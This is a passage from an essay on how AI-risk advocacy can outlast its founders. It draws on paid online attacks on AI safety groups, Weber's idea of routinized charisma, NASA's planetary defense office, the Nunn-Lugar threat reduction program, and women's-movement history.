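Some of the people who attacked AI safety groups also had financial backing. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 X posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticizing METR. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to AI investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, or to industry-funded political groups.

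Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting these arguments, so his data can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. The sudden rise could also be an ordinary reaction to the biggest AI story of the month. He acknowledges that some of the most active critics had no known connection to the industry, that a few were on the left, and that AI safety groups are well funded too. Johnston also has a side in the dispute. He published the analysis in Model Republic, which belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies.

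Model Republic's later investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, gives firmer evidence that somebody was paying for such posts. It traced links that more than 80 influencers shared on X over more than a year. The links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks. At least two dozen of the campaigns concerned AI. Some of the articles they promoted attacked "AI doomers", and only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Urban Legend declined to comment, and for most of the campaigns the links don't identify who paid.

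The accusations could still be true. A paid influencer can repeat a fair question about METR's donors, and a scientist with a Good Ventures grant can be right about AI.

The attacks also came as AI was becoming more important to the public. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which its importance rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. Even so, he thinks the attacks are working, and points out that Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". The attacks could be working despite the polling if more of the public started to worry while people close to the president learned to associate the worry with their opponents.

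### Are organizations safer?

An organization can replace a leader who has become a liability, and others can still check its published tests and data even if they distrust the person who signed them. An individual advocate who loses the public's trust can't be replaced in this way, and proposals known by that advocate's name may suffer too.

This protection is weaker if critics can discredit the organization by attacking its leader. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR partly because its chief executive had argued for open borders, a position unrelated to testing AI models. The article also objected to METR's work with RAND, a research organization that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. It compared AI safety researchers with researchers who studied disinformation on social media, and pointed to one person who had worked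 in both fields. That person's old job could be enough to make readers who already distrust disinformation research distrust AI safety research too.

Reputational damage can also spread into government through shared staff. Collin Burns reportedly lost his post at the US AI institute within days because he had worked at Anthropic, although he had done nothing to harm his own reputation.

An organization is better protected if its money, staff and allies differ from those of other groups in its field. Ten nonprofits that depend on one foundation could all lose credibility over a single scandal, as many effective altruist groups lost money over FTX. Government funding would avoid that risk, but the attack on METR over RAND shows that some audiences distrust government money too. There may be no source of funds that everyone accepts, so a field is probably safer with several kinds of donor than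 with one.

Reputation also gives individuals an advantage that a new office can't easily match. An advocate can win trust by giving something up, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google to speak freely. A government office has few ways to do that because its staff are paid to warn about the risk. An expert known to disagree with the advocates can be even more valuable, as Fei-Fei Li was for SB 53 after opposing SB 1047.

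## What can make an issue outlast the people who first carried it?

Geoffrey Hinton can't pass on to anyone else the trust he earned by leaving Google. About a century ago, the German sociologist Max Weber described a similar difficulty in religious movements, armies and political parties, which often begin with one remarkable person and can last only if they learn to manage without that person.

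### From personal authority to routine

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, thought that people accept authority on three grounds. They may believe in the rules that put somebody in charge, in a long tradition, or in one person's exceptional qualities, which he called charisma. He judged charisma only by how followers see the leader, so his examples include prophets, war heroes and a possible swindler. Followers tend to lose faith in a leader who keeps failing or does nothing for them.

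In *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination*, a chapter of the same book, Weber argued that pure charisma exists only "in the process of originating". If the group is to last, charisma has to turn into tradition, rules or a mixture of the two. This change, which he called routinization, happens largely because the leader's staff want it. A few enthusiasts will live on gifts at first, but most people eventually want a regular income and a normal family life, and the movement will break up if the work can't provide them.

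The problem becomes urgent when the leader leaves. Weber listed six ways of finding a successor, including inheritance and the search for a child with certain signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama. Three have obvious equivalents in policy work: the leader can name someone, the staff can choose someone, or the authority can attach to the post itself, as a priest's authority comes from ordination rather than personal merit.

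Weber expected loyalty to the founder to conflict with loyalty to the office. He also wrote in *Economy and Society* (1978) that once an office exists, "a new incumbent will always be appointed if a vacancy occurs". The nearly empty White House pandemic office shows that "always" is too strong, but Weber had in mind mature bureaucracies whose officials normally kept their posts for life. The head of a small American office usually has no such protection.

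In 1969, the political scientist Robert Salisbury compared the founder of an interest group to the founder of a business. The founder invests time and money to create benefits, which members pay for with their dues. The benefits may be material, such as cheap insurance, or they may be good company or the satisfaction of standing up for a belief. The group survives as long as members think the benefits are worth the dues and the founder gets enough in return, often a paid job.

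Sabatier, in *Interest Group Membership and Organization*, notes that Salisbury considered these founders crucial but thought material self-interest was their main motive. Later versions of the theory gave political belief a larger role, which better fits advocates of a neglected risk. Such advocates also have little to offer members in return for dues, because preventing a disaster benefits people who paid no dues as much as those who did.

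Groups of this kind usually need patrons. Walker (1983) surveyed 564 American interest groups and argued that they start and survive by finding money outside their own membership. Wikisum's *Walker*, an anonymous set of graduate student notes, objects that he "demonstrates almost nothing" of what he claims. That is harsh, but a survey of existing groups can't include those that closed for lack of a patron. There is even less evidence on founders. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* (1996) criticized researchers for concentrating on why people join groups and virtually ignoring the people who start them.

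### Asteroids: from one executive to an office

NASA began holding workshops on the danger from asteroids in 1992 and set up a small program office in 1998. In 2005 Congress passed a law that told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. Congress named that part of the law after George Brown, a congressman who had pressed for asteroid searches and had died six years earlier.

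For years NASA's near-Earth object program depended heavily on Lindley Johnson, a former Air Force officer and its only executive at headquarters. In *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), the NASA Office of Inspector General described the program as "a loosely structured conglomerate of research activities". It had no integrated plan or milestones, and its managers could not say how much money it needed. Its dealings with other agencies and foreign governments were mostly informal, so they presumably depended on personal contacts.

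The arrangement had worked well while the program was small. The program had spent $4 million a year and funded much of the search that found about 95 percent of the asteroids at least a kilometer wide, which could do global damage. But its budget rose to $20.5 million in fiscal 2013 and $40 million in 2014, and by 2013 the executive was overseeing 64 grants, contracts and purchase orders. He also took part in every main stage of awarding them, which the NASA Office of Inspector General thought increased the risk of error or fraud. NASA had recently given one search program $6.5 million over five years even though that program's ability to find asteroids had declined steeply.

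The auditors wanted to improve management, but their remedies would also help if Johnson left. They asked for a strategic plan, a count of the staff required and formal agreements with partners. NASA agreed to all of this, and in January 2016 it created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office. NASA credits Johnson with leading the effort. He became the first planetary defense officer, and the job that had grown up around him became a post that somebody else could hold.

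The office has now passed that test, though slowly. NASA's *SMD Web Org Chart 1.5.2026* (2026) lists Kelly Fast, who had managed the asteroid search under Johnson, as acting planetary defense officer. She was still acting three months later, when she gave the lecture announced in PSW Science's *The 2,534th Meeting of the Society* (2026). NASA advertised the vacancy publicly, and its *Planetary Defense Team* page now lists Brent Barbee, an engineer who had spent years designing asteroid missions for the agency, as the officer. Both successors already knew the field and many of the people in it.

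The routines around the office faced another test in early 2025, when NASA had only an acting administrator. A telescope in Chile had detected an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth in 2032. An international warning network had agreed years earlier to notify governments whenever the chance of an impact passed 1 percent for an object more than about 10 meters wide. It notified them in January. The estimate rose to about 3 percent in February, and further observations then brought it close to zero. Nobody had to persuade an official that this asteroid deserved attention, because experts had set the threshold in advance.

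Even so, the office hasn't met the legal target. In February 2026, Fast told a scientific meeting that NASA had found about 40 percent of roughly 25,000 asteroids larger than 140 meters, according to The Washington Times (2026). NASA's estimate in 2014 was about 10 percent, and the target was 90 percent by 2020. Money is part of the reason. The planetary defense budget reached about $150 million in 2019, when NASA was building DART, the spacecraft that changed an asteroid's path in 2022. Also in 2022, the White House proposed a deep cut to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding the remaining asteroids, and its planned launch slipped from 2026 to as late as 2028. Creating an office kept the work going after Johnson, but it did not give his successors control over the pace.

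Asteroids are also an easy issue to pass on to successors, because no industry profits from them and astronomers can count them with telescopes. An office for AI risk would lack both advantages, because companies profit from AI and its risks can't be counted in the same way.

### Nuclear weapons: two senators, a program and a nonprofit

In the autumn of 1991, Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted to help the collapsing Soviet Union control its nuclear weapons. He and Representative Les Aspin first proposed letting the Pentagon spend $1 billion on aid, but they withdrew the proposal because many colleagues thought voters wanted the money spent at home.

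Nunn tried again in November, when he and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, proposed a narrower plan to secure and dismantle the weapons. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who had just led a study of the danger, briefed them and other senators. The Senate approved the plan by 86 votes to 8, and in December President George H. W. Bush signed a law that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million. The Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks later. The opportunity to pass such a law might have been gone within months.

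The law became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. Carter, who had helped supply the idea, joined the Pentagon in 1993, oversaw the program and helped make it routine. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the nuclear weapons on their territory. Over two decades, the program helped deactivate more than 7,500 warheads.

Nunn left the Senate in January 1997. Lugar stayed until January 2013, after losing a primary election, and defended the program throughout. The staggered departures probably helped a great deal, because Congress had to renew the funding every year and, for most of the program's early life, a senator who had written the law was there to explain it.

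In 2001 Nunn and the media executive Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, with a pledge of $250 million from Turner. NTI could act where government rules prevented US agencies from acting. In August 2002 American and Russian officials removed 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a research institute near Belgrade. The Yugoslav government also wanted help with spent fuel from the institute's reactor. US agencies lacked the authority to pay for that, so NTI contributed $5 million.

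Most of the American side survived both senators' departures. In December 2014 Congress combined the program's scattered legal powers in a single act. That year the program helped pay to destroy Syrian chemical weapons aboard an American ship. Congress still gave it about $350 million in 2024. At NTI, Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, succeeded Nunn as chief executive in 2017, and Christine Wormuth, a former Army secretary, succeeded Moniz in 2025.

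The program's work with Russia largely ended. In October 2012 Moscow announced that it would not renew the agreement in its existing form, and after annexing Crimea in 2014, it stopped most of the remaining joint work on securing nuclear material. The senators' departures can't explain this, because Lugar was still in office when Russia made its first decision. The work required Russia's agreement, so no arrangement in Washington could have preserved it.

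Few advocates can copy this case directly, because Nunn controlled the committee that wrote the defense bill and the program began inside one of the largest budgets in the world. But the issue had both a government program and a private organization behind it. If Congress had closed the program, NTI would still have employed people who understood the subject, and if Turner's money had run out, the Pentagon's work would have continued. Turner's fortune shrank drastically after 2001 as the shares of his company, AOL Time Warner, collapsed. NTI later raised money from Warren Buffett and other donors.

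### Movements in abeyance

Sometimes a group, rather than one person or office, keeps an issue alive. In a 1989 study, the sociologist Verta Taylor argued that a small, committed group sustained the American women's movement through the quiet years between winning the vote in 1920 and its revival in the 1960s. Taylor called the movement's state in those years abeyance.

The National Woman's Party campaigned for an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution. Its membership fell from about 60,000 in the last years of the suffrage campaign to 4,000 by 1945 and 1,400 by 1952, when only about 200 were active. The press mocked feminists, and a bestselling 1947 book called them neurotic. The party responded by becoming more exclusive. One member described it as "an 'elect body' with a single point of agreement".

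This left later campaigners with a network of members who had long experience of lobbying, a specific proposal, and a house in Washington where they could meet. Members played an important part in creating President Kennedy's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961 and in getting a ban on sex discrimination in employment into the Civil Rights Act of 1964. When activists founded the National Organization for Women in 1966, four of the ten people who signed its original statement of purpose belonged to the older party.

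So a keeper can do useful work with very few people, provided they stay committed and nobody expects them to win soon. However, Taylor chose a movement that revived, and a similar group whose cause never came back would have attracted less study. The party's methods also had drawbacks. Its founder, Alice Paul, dominated it, and because its members were few, aging and mostly well-off, it had little contact with the women whose support a mass movement would need.

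### Networks built around a policy tool

Other networks form around a solution. Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons coined the term "instrument constituency" for the people and organizations that develop and promote one policy tool. They studied emissions trading, in which a government limits total pollution and companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Economists had proposed the idea by the late 1960s, and consultants, think tanks and firms that hoped to profit from a permit market joined them later. The United States adopted trading for the pollution that causes acid rain in 1990, and the European Union began using it for carbon dioxide in 2005.

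Voß and Simons thought such a network holds together because people expect the tool to work and also expect it to provide jobs, contracts and influence. The second expectation makes the network durable, since an economist who loses interest in acid rain can still earn money from carbon markets. This is close to Weber's point about staff who need to make a living.

In Kingdon's terms, these networks keep the policy stream going. But they also tend to apply their tool to new problems whether or not it suits them. AI auditing could develop this way. If Congress licensed independent auditors, as the draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would, auditing firms would have a financial reason to defend the rules after their sponsors had left, and just as strong a reason to defend audits that found nothing useful.

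### Five practical measures

A named successor has time to meet the contacts and learn why earlier attempts failed. Weber observed that a leader's choice confers legitimacy only if followers accept it. The best evidence comes from cases where the predecessor stayed nearby, as Nunn did at NTI and Jade Leung did at UK AISI. Success in a few organizations doesn't show that the handover caused it, and research on startups suggests that even a smooth handover recovers only part of what is lost when a founder leaves. Naming a successor also has limited use in politics, because voters choose a senator's successor and a new administration chooses its own officials. A founder who can choose may pick a copy of themselves or drive away a good colleague they passed over.

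Legal duties work more slowly. The asteroid law gave NASA a task that did not depend on anyone's enthusiasm, and it gave auditors a target to measure the program against. But the program's budget stayed at $4 million for four years after Congress set the target. An unfunded duty mostly produces an official record of failure, though that record can help the next person who asks for funds. Passing the law also requires its own policy window, so advocates who use one to create an office may have to give up something else.

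Several independent funders protect an organization from losing all its money at once. Suppose three donors each provide a third of a group's budget, and each has a 20 percent chance of withdrawing within five years for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three withdraw is 0.8 percent, compared with 20 percent if one donor provides everything. However, the chance that at least one of the three withdraws is 49 percent, so the group is less likely to close but more likely to have to cut its work. Its director must also write three sets of grant reports. The protection disappears if the donors share a risk, such as wealth from the same company.

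Shared records are a cheaper way to keep an issue going. Asteroid searches are an unusually good example, because observatories around the world send their measurements to a common center, where anyone can use them to recalculate an orbit. Political knowledge is harder to share. A candid note on why a senator changed sides would help a successor, but opponents could also use it if it leaked, so people leave out the most useful part. Interviewing officials after they leave may avoid some of this problem. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* recommends funding such interviews and cites *Statecraft*, a newsletter in which former policymakers explain how they got something done. It also notes that policymakers are often too busy to write anything down while they are still in the job.

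The fifth measure is to train more policy entrepreneurs, so that an issue depends less on any one of them. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises donors, wants donors to fund fellowships in Congress for experts and training in skills such as finding allies, drafting the necessary documents and working backward from dates like the annual budget. It also suggests judging a proposal's "policy readiness" with a list of questions, including what past efforts achieved and who would have to approve each option. A new advocate who inherited good answers to those questions would save months.

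Its evidence consists of success stories. In one, Jennifer Erickson and Greg Segal campaigned to reform the American organ transplant system, using data that suggested more than 28,000 organs a year were going unrecovered. They began to emphasize kidneys because dialysis accounts for about 1 percent of the federal budget, and within a year or two the White House had added organ donation to an order on kidney disease. Congress later ended the arrangement that had protected the system's only contractor. The campaign illustrates joining the streams well, but Erickson had previously worked in the White House, so we can't tell how much of its success came from skill and how much from contacts.

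Weber would have been skeptical of the plan, since he wrote that charisma can be "awakened" and "tested" but not taught. Mintrom has similar doubts about qualities such as tenacity. A fellowship could still test which experts have the patience for this work. A fair evaluation would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection and count how many in each group were still working on the issue ten years later. Fellowships also risk reputational spillover. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress, and critics treated the arrangement as undue influence.

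### When continuity does harm

Founders can defeat all of these measures by refusing to give up control. In 1947 some members of the National Woman's Party accused Alice Paul of treating her inner circle as an elite and everyone else as "the commonfolk". They wanted to let state branches recruit more widely, but the leadership refused then and again in 1953, losing members both times. Weber noted that a charismatic leader can resist rules about who may join, while a successor chosen by the staff usually can't. Fixed terms for directors would help, but they would also remove founders who are still the best people for the job. Paul's stubbornness was probably part of why the party still existed in 1961.

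Organizations may also come to care more about their own survival than about the problem. The usual example is March of Dimes, the American charity that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for the research behind the first successful vaccine, introduced in 1955, and three years later it took up birth defects instead of closing. That seems a reasonable use of a skilled organization that had finished its work. Putting survival first does more damage when the work is unfinished, because a group that needs its grants may drop an unpopular warning or avoid admitting that a rival's proposal is better. Donors could ask for regular outside reviews that could recommend closure, but staff would then spend time defending their jobs, and a review held in a quiet decade might lead an organization to close just before a policy window opened.

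Routines can also preserve an outdated picture of the danger. NASA's legal target covers asteroids at least 140 meters wide. In 2010, a National Research Council panel recommended that NASA also look for objects as small as 30 to 50 meters. In February 2013, an object about 18 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. The larger threshold was still a sensible priority, since bigger asteroids do much more harm, but the case shows how an agency can keep working to a number in a law after expert advice has changed. For AI, which changes within months, the yearly review of SB 53's definitions is a partial safeguard.

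Cooperative Threat Reduction was similarly limited by geography. Congress had created it for the former Soviet Union, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, its staff had the skills to secure dangerous weapons elsewhere but not the authority. Lugar introduced a bill to extend the program in 2002, and the following year Congress allowed some of the money to be used in other countries. One of the first projects destroyed a forgotten stock of chemical weapons in Albania. The staff had kept their expertise for a decade, but the program still needed Lugar, who had helped write the original law and was still in the Senate, to get the law changed.
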